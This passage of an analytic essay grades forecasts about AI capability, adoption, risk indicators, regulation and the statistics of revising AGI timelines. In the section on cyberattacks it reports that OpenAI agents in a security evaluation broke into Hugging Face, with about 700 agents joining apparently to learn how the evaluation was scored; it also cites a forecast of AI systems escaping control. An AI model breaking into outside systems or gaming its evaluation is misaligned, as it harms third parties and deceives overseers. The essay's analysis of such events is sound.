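Altman's claim about agents did less well. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, argues that no other kind of work got an equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport concludes that agents failed to live up to their hype. But Altman wrote only that they "may" join the workforce, and coding is a large exception to Newport's conclusion.

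### How the sceptics grade themselves

Sceptics publish more complete scorecards than lab leaders do. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his forecasts by confidence and put seventeen in the highest group. He later counted sixteen of those as correct. That is 94%, about what we would expect if he had been 95% sure of each.

Most of the seventeen forecasts were easy to get right. At least nine were forecasts that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, weak regulation in the United States or chatbots' invented facts. Three of those nine, about unreliability, invented facts and reasoning errors, overlap heavily with one another and with a separate forecast that agents would be far from reliable. In Tetlock's tournament, always predicting no change beat most individual participants, and it would have done well on this list too.

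Marcus's forecast that no system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025 is more informative. He had chosen the tasks for a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, so someone with opposing views had agreed that they were a fair test. Marcus reports that no system solved more than four, and that perhaps none solved any.

Brooks has reviewed his 2018 forecasts every January and intends to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic.

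Brooks's format makes this verdict hard to interpret. Most of his forecasts give only a year before which something will not happen. Of the 32 forecasts in his tables on cars and on robotics and AI, only six include a latest date. A "not before" forecast with no latest date fails only if the event comes early, and counts as correct even if the event comes 30 years later or never. When he calls himself too optimistic, he is treating the "not before" dates as best guesses. For example, 2025 was the first year in which he thought driverless taxis could serve ten major cities, and Waymo served five that year.

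In mid-2026, Brooks also marked seven forecasts as settled before their deadlines, which fall between 2026 and 2028. He is probably right about most of them. For instance, no robot can reliably help an elderly person out of bed, so robots that offer several kinds of physical care are very unlikely to be on sale before 2028. But the table includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, so it omits all seven.

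Brooks predicted in 2018 that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. A bigger difficulty is that language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so the result depends heavily on who grades the forecast. If they don't count, the forecast is still open, since a successor could arrive by 2027.

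Several of Brooks's other forecasts are about opinion. He predicted, for example, that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such a forecast can come true even while deep learning keeps improving, so it doesn't test anyone's understanding of the technology.

### Capability, adoption or date?

A lab leader whose prediction doesn't come true on time can still argue that AI had the ability and people were slow to use it. Anthropic's code partly supports this argument. By October 2025, AI was writing 90% of the code on some of its teams, using models available to the whole company. The other teams could perhaps have moved faster, though their work may have been harder for AI.

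Most of the other misses came from limits in what AI could do rather than from slow adoption. ChatGPT Agent had trouble with a drop-down menu, and Brooks reported in mid-2026 that Tesla's robotaxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. People did use Waymo's cars, which could carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. ChatGPT Agent and Tesla's robotaxis could do the job some of the time, but not reliably enough to be left alone. Hinton's radiology forecast also missed because of reliability, since reading one type of scan well is only part of the job.

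Most of the lab claims were more wrong about timing than about direction. AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code within about a year of the deadline. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, so agents had changed at least that company's output. But a forecast that is late enough is wrong for anyone who relied on its date, such as someone who bought a Tesla in 2019 expecting it to earn money as a robotaxi the following year.

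The sceptics in the table were mostly right about jobs and reliability, but their predictions about investment were poor. In 2024, Marcus doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum. It did, at a valuation of over $150 billion, and he admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He then suggested that valuations might fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose to $500 billion that year.

Marcus was right that AI companies would make little or no profit in 2025, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI more than quadrupled that year. A company can lose money while demand for its product grows quickly, so "adoption" is too broad a word for what the sceptics got right. They were right that AI would not quickly replace workers or pay for itself, but that doesn't show they foresaw how much people would use it.

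The table makes the sceptics look more accurate about capability than they were, because it includes only dated claims and they seldom date their claims about what AI can't do. It omits LeCun's example of a physical table and Marcus's "wall" because neither claim has a date. The clearest dated case is Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis that let passengers choose their destination. If Waymo's service counts, he was at least seven years too pessimistic.

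Brooks argues that Waymo's service doesn't count as driverless, because staff can instruct its cars remotely and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his view. Traffic lights went dark, requests for human confirmation overwhelmed Waymo's staff, and stationary cars blocked intersections. But Brooks counts services like Waymo's when he grades his forecast that driverless taxis won't reach 50 large American cities before 2028. By that standard, his forecast about free choice of destination has already failed.

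### What a hand-picked list can support

Fourteen claims by six people can't establish an error rate for either group, and the comparison is unfair because the way the claims were selected makes the labs look worse. Musk's claim about a million robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists are famous because they failed, and people don't tend to remember when a company released a product on schedule. The sceptics' claims come mostly from their own complete lists, which include many safe predictions.

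The claims also differ in difficulty and in how confidently they were made. Marcus was nearly certain of his seventeen, while Altman and Amodei hedged several of theirs with "may". A claim that something may happen is hardly wrong if it doesn't. Three of the six lab misses or partial misses in the table would look milder if the speakers had given probabilities: Altman's claim about agents, Amodei's about essentially all code and, less clearly, Musk's, which he qualified with "probably".

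Yearly catalogues that grade every prediction avoid the worst of this selection problem. The State of AI Report grades all its forecasts for 2025 to 2026, including partial successes that a list of famous quotations would leave out. It predicted that opposition to data centres would affect American elections in 2026. Opposition became a campaign issue and critics won primaries, but the report graded the forecast "partial" because the effect on the November results wasn't yet known.

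Even in a complete catalogue, whether a prediction counts as a hit can depend on its wording. The same report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on "a major leaderboard", and this counted as a hit when the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a web development ranking in July 2026. The report acknowledges that Kimi K3 did not lead overall, so a prediction of an overall lead would have been a miss.

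These catalogues also cover different people. The State of AI Report comes from investors, and the lists kept by Marcus and Brooks cover only their own predictions. A proper test of lab leaders would collect every dated claim from their interviews and essays over several years, as Arb did with the science-fiction writers, and would record how confident each speaker sounded. Redwood suggests an easier improvement, which is for AI companies to publish more forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months, with clear criteria for deciding whether they came true.

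## Forecasts of AI risk indicators

Lab leaders and sceptics mostly predict what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Members of the safety community also forecast four kinds of risk indicator. A dangerous capability is one that could help to cause serious harm, such as finding flaws in software. An incident is a case in which somebody misuses AI or an AI does something its developers did not want. Harm is the damage that results, such as deaths or stolen money. Society's reaction includes public opinion, company policy and law.

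A model may be able to hack a bank long before anyone uses it to do so, and a hack that causes no losses may still lead to a new law. Correctly predicting that AI will learn to hack therefore does not show that AI hacking will cause large losses.

### OpenAI's risk levels

In four questions of the AI Digest survey for 2025, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a higher risk level under its Preparedness Framework by the end of 2025. OpenAI used the framework to rate its models from "low" to "critical" in several areas of risk, based on what they could do before it added safeguards. Epoch AI published the outcomes used here.

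| Area | Level in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Reached |
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Reached |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Not resolved |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | High | 30% | Reached |

The three resolved forecasts gave probabilities of 65%, 60% and 30%, for an expected total of 1.55 increases, and all three increases occurred. If the questions were independent, the chance of this would be about 12%. But a single, more capable model can raise several ratings at once, so the chance could be as high as 30%. This is weak evidence that respondents underestimated dangerous capabilities.

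The increases in autonomy and cybersecurity came early in the year. Binksmith and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3-mini model and its Deep Research agent had reached "medium" before OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance within a year, and thinks it equally likely to arrive in any month, should give it about a 20% chance within the first three months:

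1 − (1 − 0.60)^(3/12) = 0.20

Respondents were right to expect these two increases, but they probably did not expect them so soon.

The persuasion question never resolved because OpenAI's new framework dropped persuasion. Without a published rating, nobody could tell whether OpenAI's models would have reached "high". The company said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

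The change of framework also made it unclear how to resolve the CBRN question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked only biological and chemical risks and defined the levels differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Metaculus hosted a question with the same wording, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*. In July 2026, the site still showed a 10% probability and no outcome.

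Whether the forecasts look good depends on whether the CBRN question is included. The respondents' median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.14 without it and 0.26 with it, which is slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

Under the old definition, a model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to develop anything truly new, which still seems correct. But they gave too little weight to the chance that it would help beginners.

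A lab's ratings of its own models are an imperfect way to score forecasts, even when the definitions stay the same. OpenAI chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. As with Cybench, some respondents expected it to under-report. But a company can raise its precautions before it is sure that a model is dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says companies "proactively" added safeguards to several models in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. A cautious company and a careless one could give the same model different ratings, so these questions partly tested how well respondents could predict OpenAI's behaviour.

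The levels are also coarse. A model that barely qualifies as "high" gets the same rating as one far above the threshold, so a grader can't calculate a forecast ratio or measure how wrong respondents were.

### The virology test

A test with a numerical score avoids most of these problems. For its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments.

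Most participants expected AI to match a group of top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. For a forecaster who named 2030, the signed error is about −5 years. AI had probably also met another of the study's milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

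Specialists and generalists both made this mistake, one of the largest underestimates in the record of risk forecasts. However, the test measures whether AI can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, not whether a person using AI can do the work.

### Help for beginners in the laboratory

In a later experiment, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested directly whether AI helps novices with practical lab work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

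| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| *Outcome* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | *0.8 times* |

Forecasters overestimated AI this time. The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial gives no evidence that AI made them worse. About four novices succeeded with AI and five without it, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the result still counts against the forecasts. If AI had raised the true success rate to even the 16% that superforecasters predicted, a group of about 77 people would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

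Superforecasters came closest, and virologists missed by the most, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30%, over four times the actual share, and expected AI to raise it by a smaller proportion than the other forecasters did. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

The results of the virology test and the laboratory trial are compatible, because a model can correctly identify an expert's next step while a beginner using it still fails to ask the right question or carry out the answer. The trial is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's "high" rating, which is supposed to mean that a model meaningfully helps people with basic training. GPT-5.2 came out months after the trial's models and may help more, but a company's own tests of a model are weaker evidence of practical help than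 a randomised trial with people.

### From capability to the risk of an epidemic

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had already done so, so on a simple reading their estimate should have risen fivefold.

Parry and colleagues surveyed experts later in 2025, who also gave a median of 0.3% for a similar disaster in 2028. This was a different sample answering a slightly different question, so the result does not prove that anyone failed to change their estimate as they had said they would. But it is a reason to doubt that experts' estimates of the risk if AI gains a capability predict what experts will believe once AI has it.

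Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

No one will be able to check these estimates soon. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.01. The experts in the 2025 study also thought that strong protections on AI models and screening by laboratory suppliers could cancel most of the added risk. So if AI becomes dangerous and no epidemic follows, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it.

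### Early warnings about fake text and video

Some well-known warnings about misuse are old enough to check. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had given no date or probability for such misuse, so its decision was a precaution rather than a failed forecast.

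In June 2018 the Yale law researcher Rebecca Crootof made a more precise prediction about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. She bet another researcher that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. The video had to get over two million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018). No video is known to have met the terms of the bet. A manipulated video of the journalist Jim Acosta did cause a stir around that year's American midterms, but it was a sped-up clip rather than a deepfake, according to InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*.

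The warnings returned for the 2024 elections, by which time AI could make far better fakes. *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the fears of two political consultants, who pointed out that about 44,000 votes in three states had decided the 2020 presidential election. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy* later sided with the doubters, including Tim Hwang, who had arranged the 2018 bet. A Diálogo Político essay (2025) calls the warnings "overblown or at least premature" because few people saw AI-generated content in most of the 2024 elections and it did not change the results.

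One likely reason is that political liars did not need AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that 39 of the 78 were meant to deceive. It estimated that each of the 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor.

By the 2026 midterms, deepfakes had become an ordinary campaign tool. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a video in which the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appears to read his old social media posts aloud. A national Republican committee released it, with "AI Generated" in tiny letters in one corner. Predictions that campaigns would use deepfakes in 2018 were therefore about eight years early. The prediction that a deepfake would decide a major election has not come true, as far as anyone can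 tell.

The safety community shared this mistake but was not its source. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda by 2024, and Collier remarks that even people who were fairly sceptical of AI had the same worry. Kokotajlo thinks he erred partly by assuming that technology companies would keep taking sides in politics. In a comment on Second Thoughts, he adds that *AI 2027* does not repeat the prediction, since it depicts no wave of propaganda by mid-2026.

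### Cyberattacks, loss of control and large losses

Dated forecasts of more serious incidents are scarce, and most have not yet resolved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Nobody seems to have published a dated probability for an event like this, so it can't be used to measure forecasters' calibration. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey that closed right before the incident.

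Forecasts of catastrophe for 2026 will be nearly useless for measuring bias. In January, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance on Planned Obsolescence that by the end of the year some AI systems would be operating beyond anyone's control and would withstand even the US military's efforts to stop them. If this doesn't happen, her Brier score will be 0.000025, and someone who said 5% will score 0.0025. Both scores are excellent, even though the second forecaster thought the disaster ten times as likely.

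Forecasts about smaller disasters should eventually be more informative. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance by 2031 of roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

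Financial losses are easier to count, but AI's share of them is still hard to measure. The FBI recorded $10.3 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, an average rise of about 27% a year. At the same rate, losses in 2026 would be about $26.6 billion. The panel's experts forecast $25 billion if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, so the trend lies between their forecasts. Losses near $31 billion could result from AI helping criminals, but also from more victims reporting crimes. The FBI's total can therefore be used to check the dollar forecast, but not whether the experts were right about the cause.

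### Public concern

The AI Digest survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly polls. The share was about 0.4% in late 2024, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. Measured in doublings, respondents expected 3.3 to 4.5 times the actual increase, depending on which months are used for the starting value. That is a larger proportional overestimate than on any of the survey's benchmarks.

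The error is small in absolute terms. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a month, so the outcome corresponds to roughly six people per poll and the forecast to 20. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. The few who forecast more than 5% were more clearly mistaken, since some of them expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading public issue within a year.

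The question is also a poor measure of worry. A person can be very anxious about AI and still name inflation or immigration as the country's main problem. Cotra, whose forecast on this question was somewhat too high, would prefer to track where AI ranks among all issues. The error still fits a wider pattern, because *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention to AI, according to its authors' August review. People who spend their days thinking about AI may overestimate how much other people do. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff were an exception in the 2025 survey and did particularly well on this question.

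Newer forecasts show concern growing. Cotra's median for December 2026 is 2%, the same figure that proved too high for 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the answer to *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* to be 11.7% by January 2028. That would be almost 19 times the 2025 outcome, so the result will show whether forecasters have corrected their earlier overestimate or made it larger.

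### Regulation

The longest graded list of forecasts about regulation comes from the State of AI Report, which is written by investors. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the investors' verdicts on all their past forecasts, including those about governance.

| Made in | Forecast for the next year | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes its governance | Miss |
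| 2022 | An elected US, UK or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 2023 | Global governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2023 | Authorities investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial |
| 2024 | The EU applies its AI Act more softly than people expected | Partial |
| 2025 | An AI-enabled cyberattack leads to an emergency debate at the UN or NATO | Partial |
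| 2025 | President Trump bans state AI laws and the Supreme Court overturns the ban | Partial |

The only full hit is a forecast that governments would do little. The three forecasts of a strong official response to a danger from AI (the biosafety rules, the election investigation and the emergency debate) produced one miss and two partial hits, and the partial grades are generous. The report's comment on the election forecast was "Not yet, but there's still time", which describes a miss at the deadline. The UN Security Council did debate AI risks in September 2026, but not in response to an attack.

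Seven forecasts by one team of investors are too few to show that people overestimate regulation in general, and a more recent event suggests the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The institute applied its rule correctly, but the suspension should still have surprised a forecaster who expected governments to stay out of such decisions until 2030.

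### Did the risks come before the capabilities?

An independent online tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. About a year after publication, the tracker's creator concluded that most of the scenario's capability predictions were running late while its predictions about safety, security and governance were on time or early, which would mean that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them.

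| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The scorecard does not support such a broad conclusion. Only four of the 53 predictions are marked "behind", so it seems unlikely that most of the capability predictions are late. When a reader objected, the creator narrowed the claim to a few cases, including scores on two benchmarks, the size of training runs and AI's effect on the speed of research. The headline figure of 51% confirmed, ahead or on track includes ten predictions whose dates may not have arrived, and only 26% of the 53 are confirmed.

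The main example of a risk arriving earlier than predicted is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 after the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The tracker matches this to Agent-2, an AI that appears in the scenario in January 2027, so the prediction seems to have come true about nine months early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by forecasters who had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecasts, matches it instead to a passage set in late 2025, in which an earlier AI's training in coding also makes it a good hacker. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late. But the best score on the hacking test Cybench had already reached 82% by the end of 2025, so the late-2025 passage was arguably on time.

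Mythos is also a poor example of a risk arriving before the capabilities that cause it. FutureSearch quotes Anthropic's security testers, who attributed the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, the same capabilities that *AI 2027* expected to produce it. Some measures of capability, such as SWE-Bench Verified, did lag, but a model can fall short of a forecast on one test while its broader abilities keep pace. The regrading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which does not suggest a large delay in capabilities either.

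The governance examples depend on loose matching. In *AI 2027*, the leading lab sidelines or fires some staff who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the US defense secretary's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge later blocked that decision. In both cases officials or managers treated concern about safety as disloyalty, but a government's dispute with a company is a different event from a lab acting against its own staff. A grader who accepts such loose matches will count many predictions as having come true early.

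Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, to help them strengthen their defences. The model's test results are evidence of a dangerous capability, and the restricted release is Anthropic's reaction to it, but neither is evidence that the harm described in *AI 2027* is ahead of schedule.

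## Do AGI timelines move in predictable directions?

Nobody can yet grade a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035, but a forecaster's revisions to that date can reveal a bias before anyone knows the outcome. If the date moves earlier year after year, anyone who noticed the pattern early could have improved the forecast by moving the date further in that direction straight away.

### Why a date can drift when a probability should not

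A rational forecaster expects her future probability to equal, on average, her current one. Suppose Mia gives a 60% chance that an AI will pass some test, and a report due tomorrow will move her to either 80% or 40%. If the two are equally likely, her average forecast tomorrow is 60%, the same as today. If she thought the report had a three-in-four chance of moving her to 80%, her average forecast tomorrow would be 70%, so she should already be at 70%.

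A median date can drift even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, as long as it has not arrived before. The median wait is the number of years, n, after which the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived has fallen to one half:

0.95ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years

The predicted wait for AGI stays the same length, so the predicted date moves one year later every year, as do the researchers' dates for unsolved tasks.

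The forecaster's probabilities still don't drift on average. The chance of AGI within 14 years starts at 51.2%. If the first year passes without AGI, the chance of meeting the same deadline drops to 48.7%, and if AGI arrives in that year, it rises to 100%. Weighting these by 95% and 5% gives 51.2% again. But people stop forecasting AGI once it exists, so every series of forecast AGI dates comes from years in which it didn't arrive. We should therefore expect the dates to move somewhat later.

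The amount of slippage depends on how a forecaster spreads the probability over future years.

| Chance of AGI in the coming years | Median wait | Change in the date after a year without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 20 years | 10 years | 0.5 years later |
| 5% in any year if it has not arrived before | 13.5 years | 1 year later |
| 10 points a year for five years, then 1 point a year | 5 years | 5 years later |

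The last row describes someone who expects AGI either soon or not for decades. After one year without AGI, 90 of the original 100 points of probability remain, so the new median is the date by which the next 45 points are used up. The next four years account for 40 of those points, at 10 a year, and the remaining five points take another five years, at one a year. The median moves back five years after a single year without AGI, so a large slip in one year can be rational.

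Time passing without AGI can never move a forecast's median date earlier, whatever the shape of its probability distribution. A shift to an earlier date therefore needs more explanation than a shift to a later one, because the forecaster must have seen news or changed an argument or method.

### Two tests of revisions

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simple test of whether forecasters use all the information they have. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, argues that if they do, one revision should not help to predict the next. A grader can fit the equation

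next revision = a + b × last revision

and check whether b is zero. Suppose someone's AGI date goes from 2060 to 2048, 2042 and 2039. The revisions are −12, −6 and −3 years, so b is 0.5. If the pattern continued, the revisions would add up to −24 years, and the forecaster should have gone straight to 2036. The constant, a, allows for a steady slip of the kind that the passage of time produces.

Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. So if AI forecasters update slowly, they are like many other professional forecasters. But *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, found that the evidence of inefficiency was no longer significant once the tests allowed for the serial correlation that rational forecasts would have produced in the same data.

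Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes:

movement = Σ (change in p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

On average, a rational forecaster's total movement equals the fall in their uncertainty. For example, the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%. The uncertainty is then 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16, and it falls to zero once both coins have landed. If the first coin is tails, the probability drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If the first coin is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the fall in uncertainty.

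People who overreact to news change their forecasts too much for the amount of uncertainty the news removes, and people who underreact change them too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, which suggests overreaction, whereas Nordhaus's results suggest underreaction.

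Both results can be right if the mistake depends on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to a routine model release and underreact to a real change in the pace of progress.

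The movement test is seriously limited for AGI forecasts because it requires probabilities, and most forecasters publish only a date. A five-year revision is large for a forecaster who was confident of the date to within three years, but small for one who was confident only to within fifty. To apply the test to dates, a grader would also need to know how uncertain each forecaster was.

Even when a forecaster gives probabilities, one person's record is too short to test for excess movement. In late 2020 Kokotajlo gave roughly a 50% chance that AI would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, and in January 2026 his median for AGI was the end of 2030. If both forecasts refer to the same event and he went up to 70% in between, his movement would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, with no fall in uncertainty. That looks like too much movement, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on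 data with a total movement below 3, and it would take almost 40 records like this one to reach that total.

### Momentum on Metaculus

Metaculus has enough questions to test short-run momentum properly. Scott Alexander noticed a question on which the crowd's probability fell almost every day, and asked whether this was suspicious. This could happen if forecasters updated one by one after news broke, so that old forecasts slowed the median's fall for weeks.

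*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checks about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus for correlation between one day's change in the forecast and the next day's. Overall, the correlation was negative, so rises tended to precede falls. This is probably noise, because on a question with few forecasters, one unusual answer can move the median until the next person moves it back. The largest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, meaning that a one-point rise would predict a further rise of a tenth of a point the next day. The momentum disappeared over two days, and the analyst admitted having to "torture the data" to find any momentum at all.

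A steady fall can also be rational, as a commenter on the study showed. Suppose the question is whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will land on zero within ten days. The probability starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 47% after four days, 19% after eight and 0% after ten. The probability that AGI will arrive by 2030 should also drift down in any year without much news.

Another exchange in the comments concerns log odds, which are useful for comparing test scores but unsuitable for testing whether forecasts drift predictably. Suppose a forecaster at 80% is equally likely to move to 90% or 70%. The average probability stays at 80%, but the average log odds rise from 1.39 to 1.52, so a grader using log odds would find drift in a rational forecast.

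The Metaculus result is reassuring about the site's day-to-day forecasts, but it can't show whether people take years to adjust to a change in the pace of AI progress.

### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

Surveys of AI researchers provide the longest series, though the early ones used different definitions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers collected around 2012 and 2013.

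| Year of answers | Source | What AI must be able to do | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
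| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. A constant yearly chance of AGI would have moved it to 2067, so the 2022 respondents were somewhat more optimistic about progress than the 2016 group. Then the date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for automating every occupation moved even more, from 2164 to 2116.

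These jumps probably did not come from a change in who answered. In 2023 the organisers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The questions were also nearly identical, as AI Impacts notes in its FAQ.

The wording of the question has a larger effect than any of these revisions. In 2023, the median was 17 years away among respondents asked to name a year and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. The organisers split respondents evenly between the two versions, so this shouldn't create a false trend within their series. But a comparison between surveys with different wording could easily show a 13-year revision even if nobody had changed their forecast.

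The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers and got 2058 instead of 2061, a difference three times as large as the change in the forecast between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In one reanalysis, AI Impacts recommends combining the task and occupation questions, whose dates moved by very different amounts in 2023.

Asking the same people twice is the best way to rule out a change of respondents as the reason a forecast moved. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 researchers from 2016 and 2019, and the researchers' combined date for AGI moved from 2062 to 2076. If they had still expected AGI to be the same number of years away, the date would have moved by only about three years. The rest of the 14-year shift could be chance, since the change was not statistically significant. Over the same period, the date from separate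 samples moved only from 2058 to 2060, so individual forecasts can change considerably even when the figure for the whole field is stable.

The three AI Impacts surveys give only two revisions, so there is only one pair to test for correlation. Both revisions went in the same direction, which would happen half the time by chance. Some evidence suggests that the next revision went the other way. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics by about 2050. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median was about 2054. The two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers. If they are comparable, the researchers switched to a later date less than two years before AI solved such problems.

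### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

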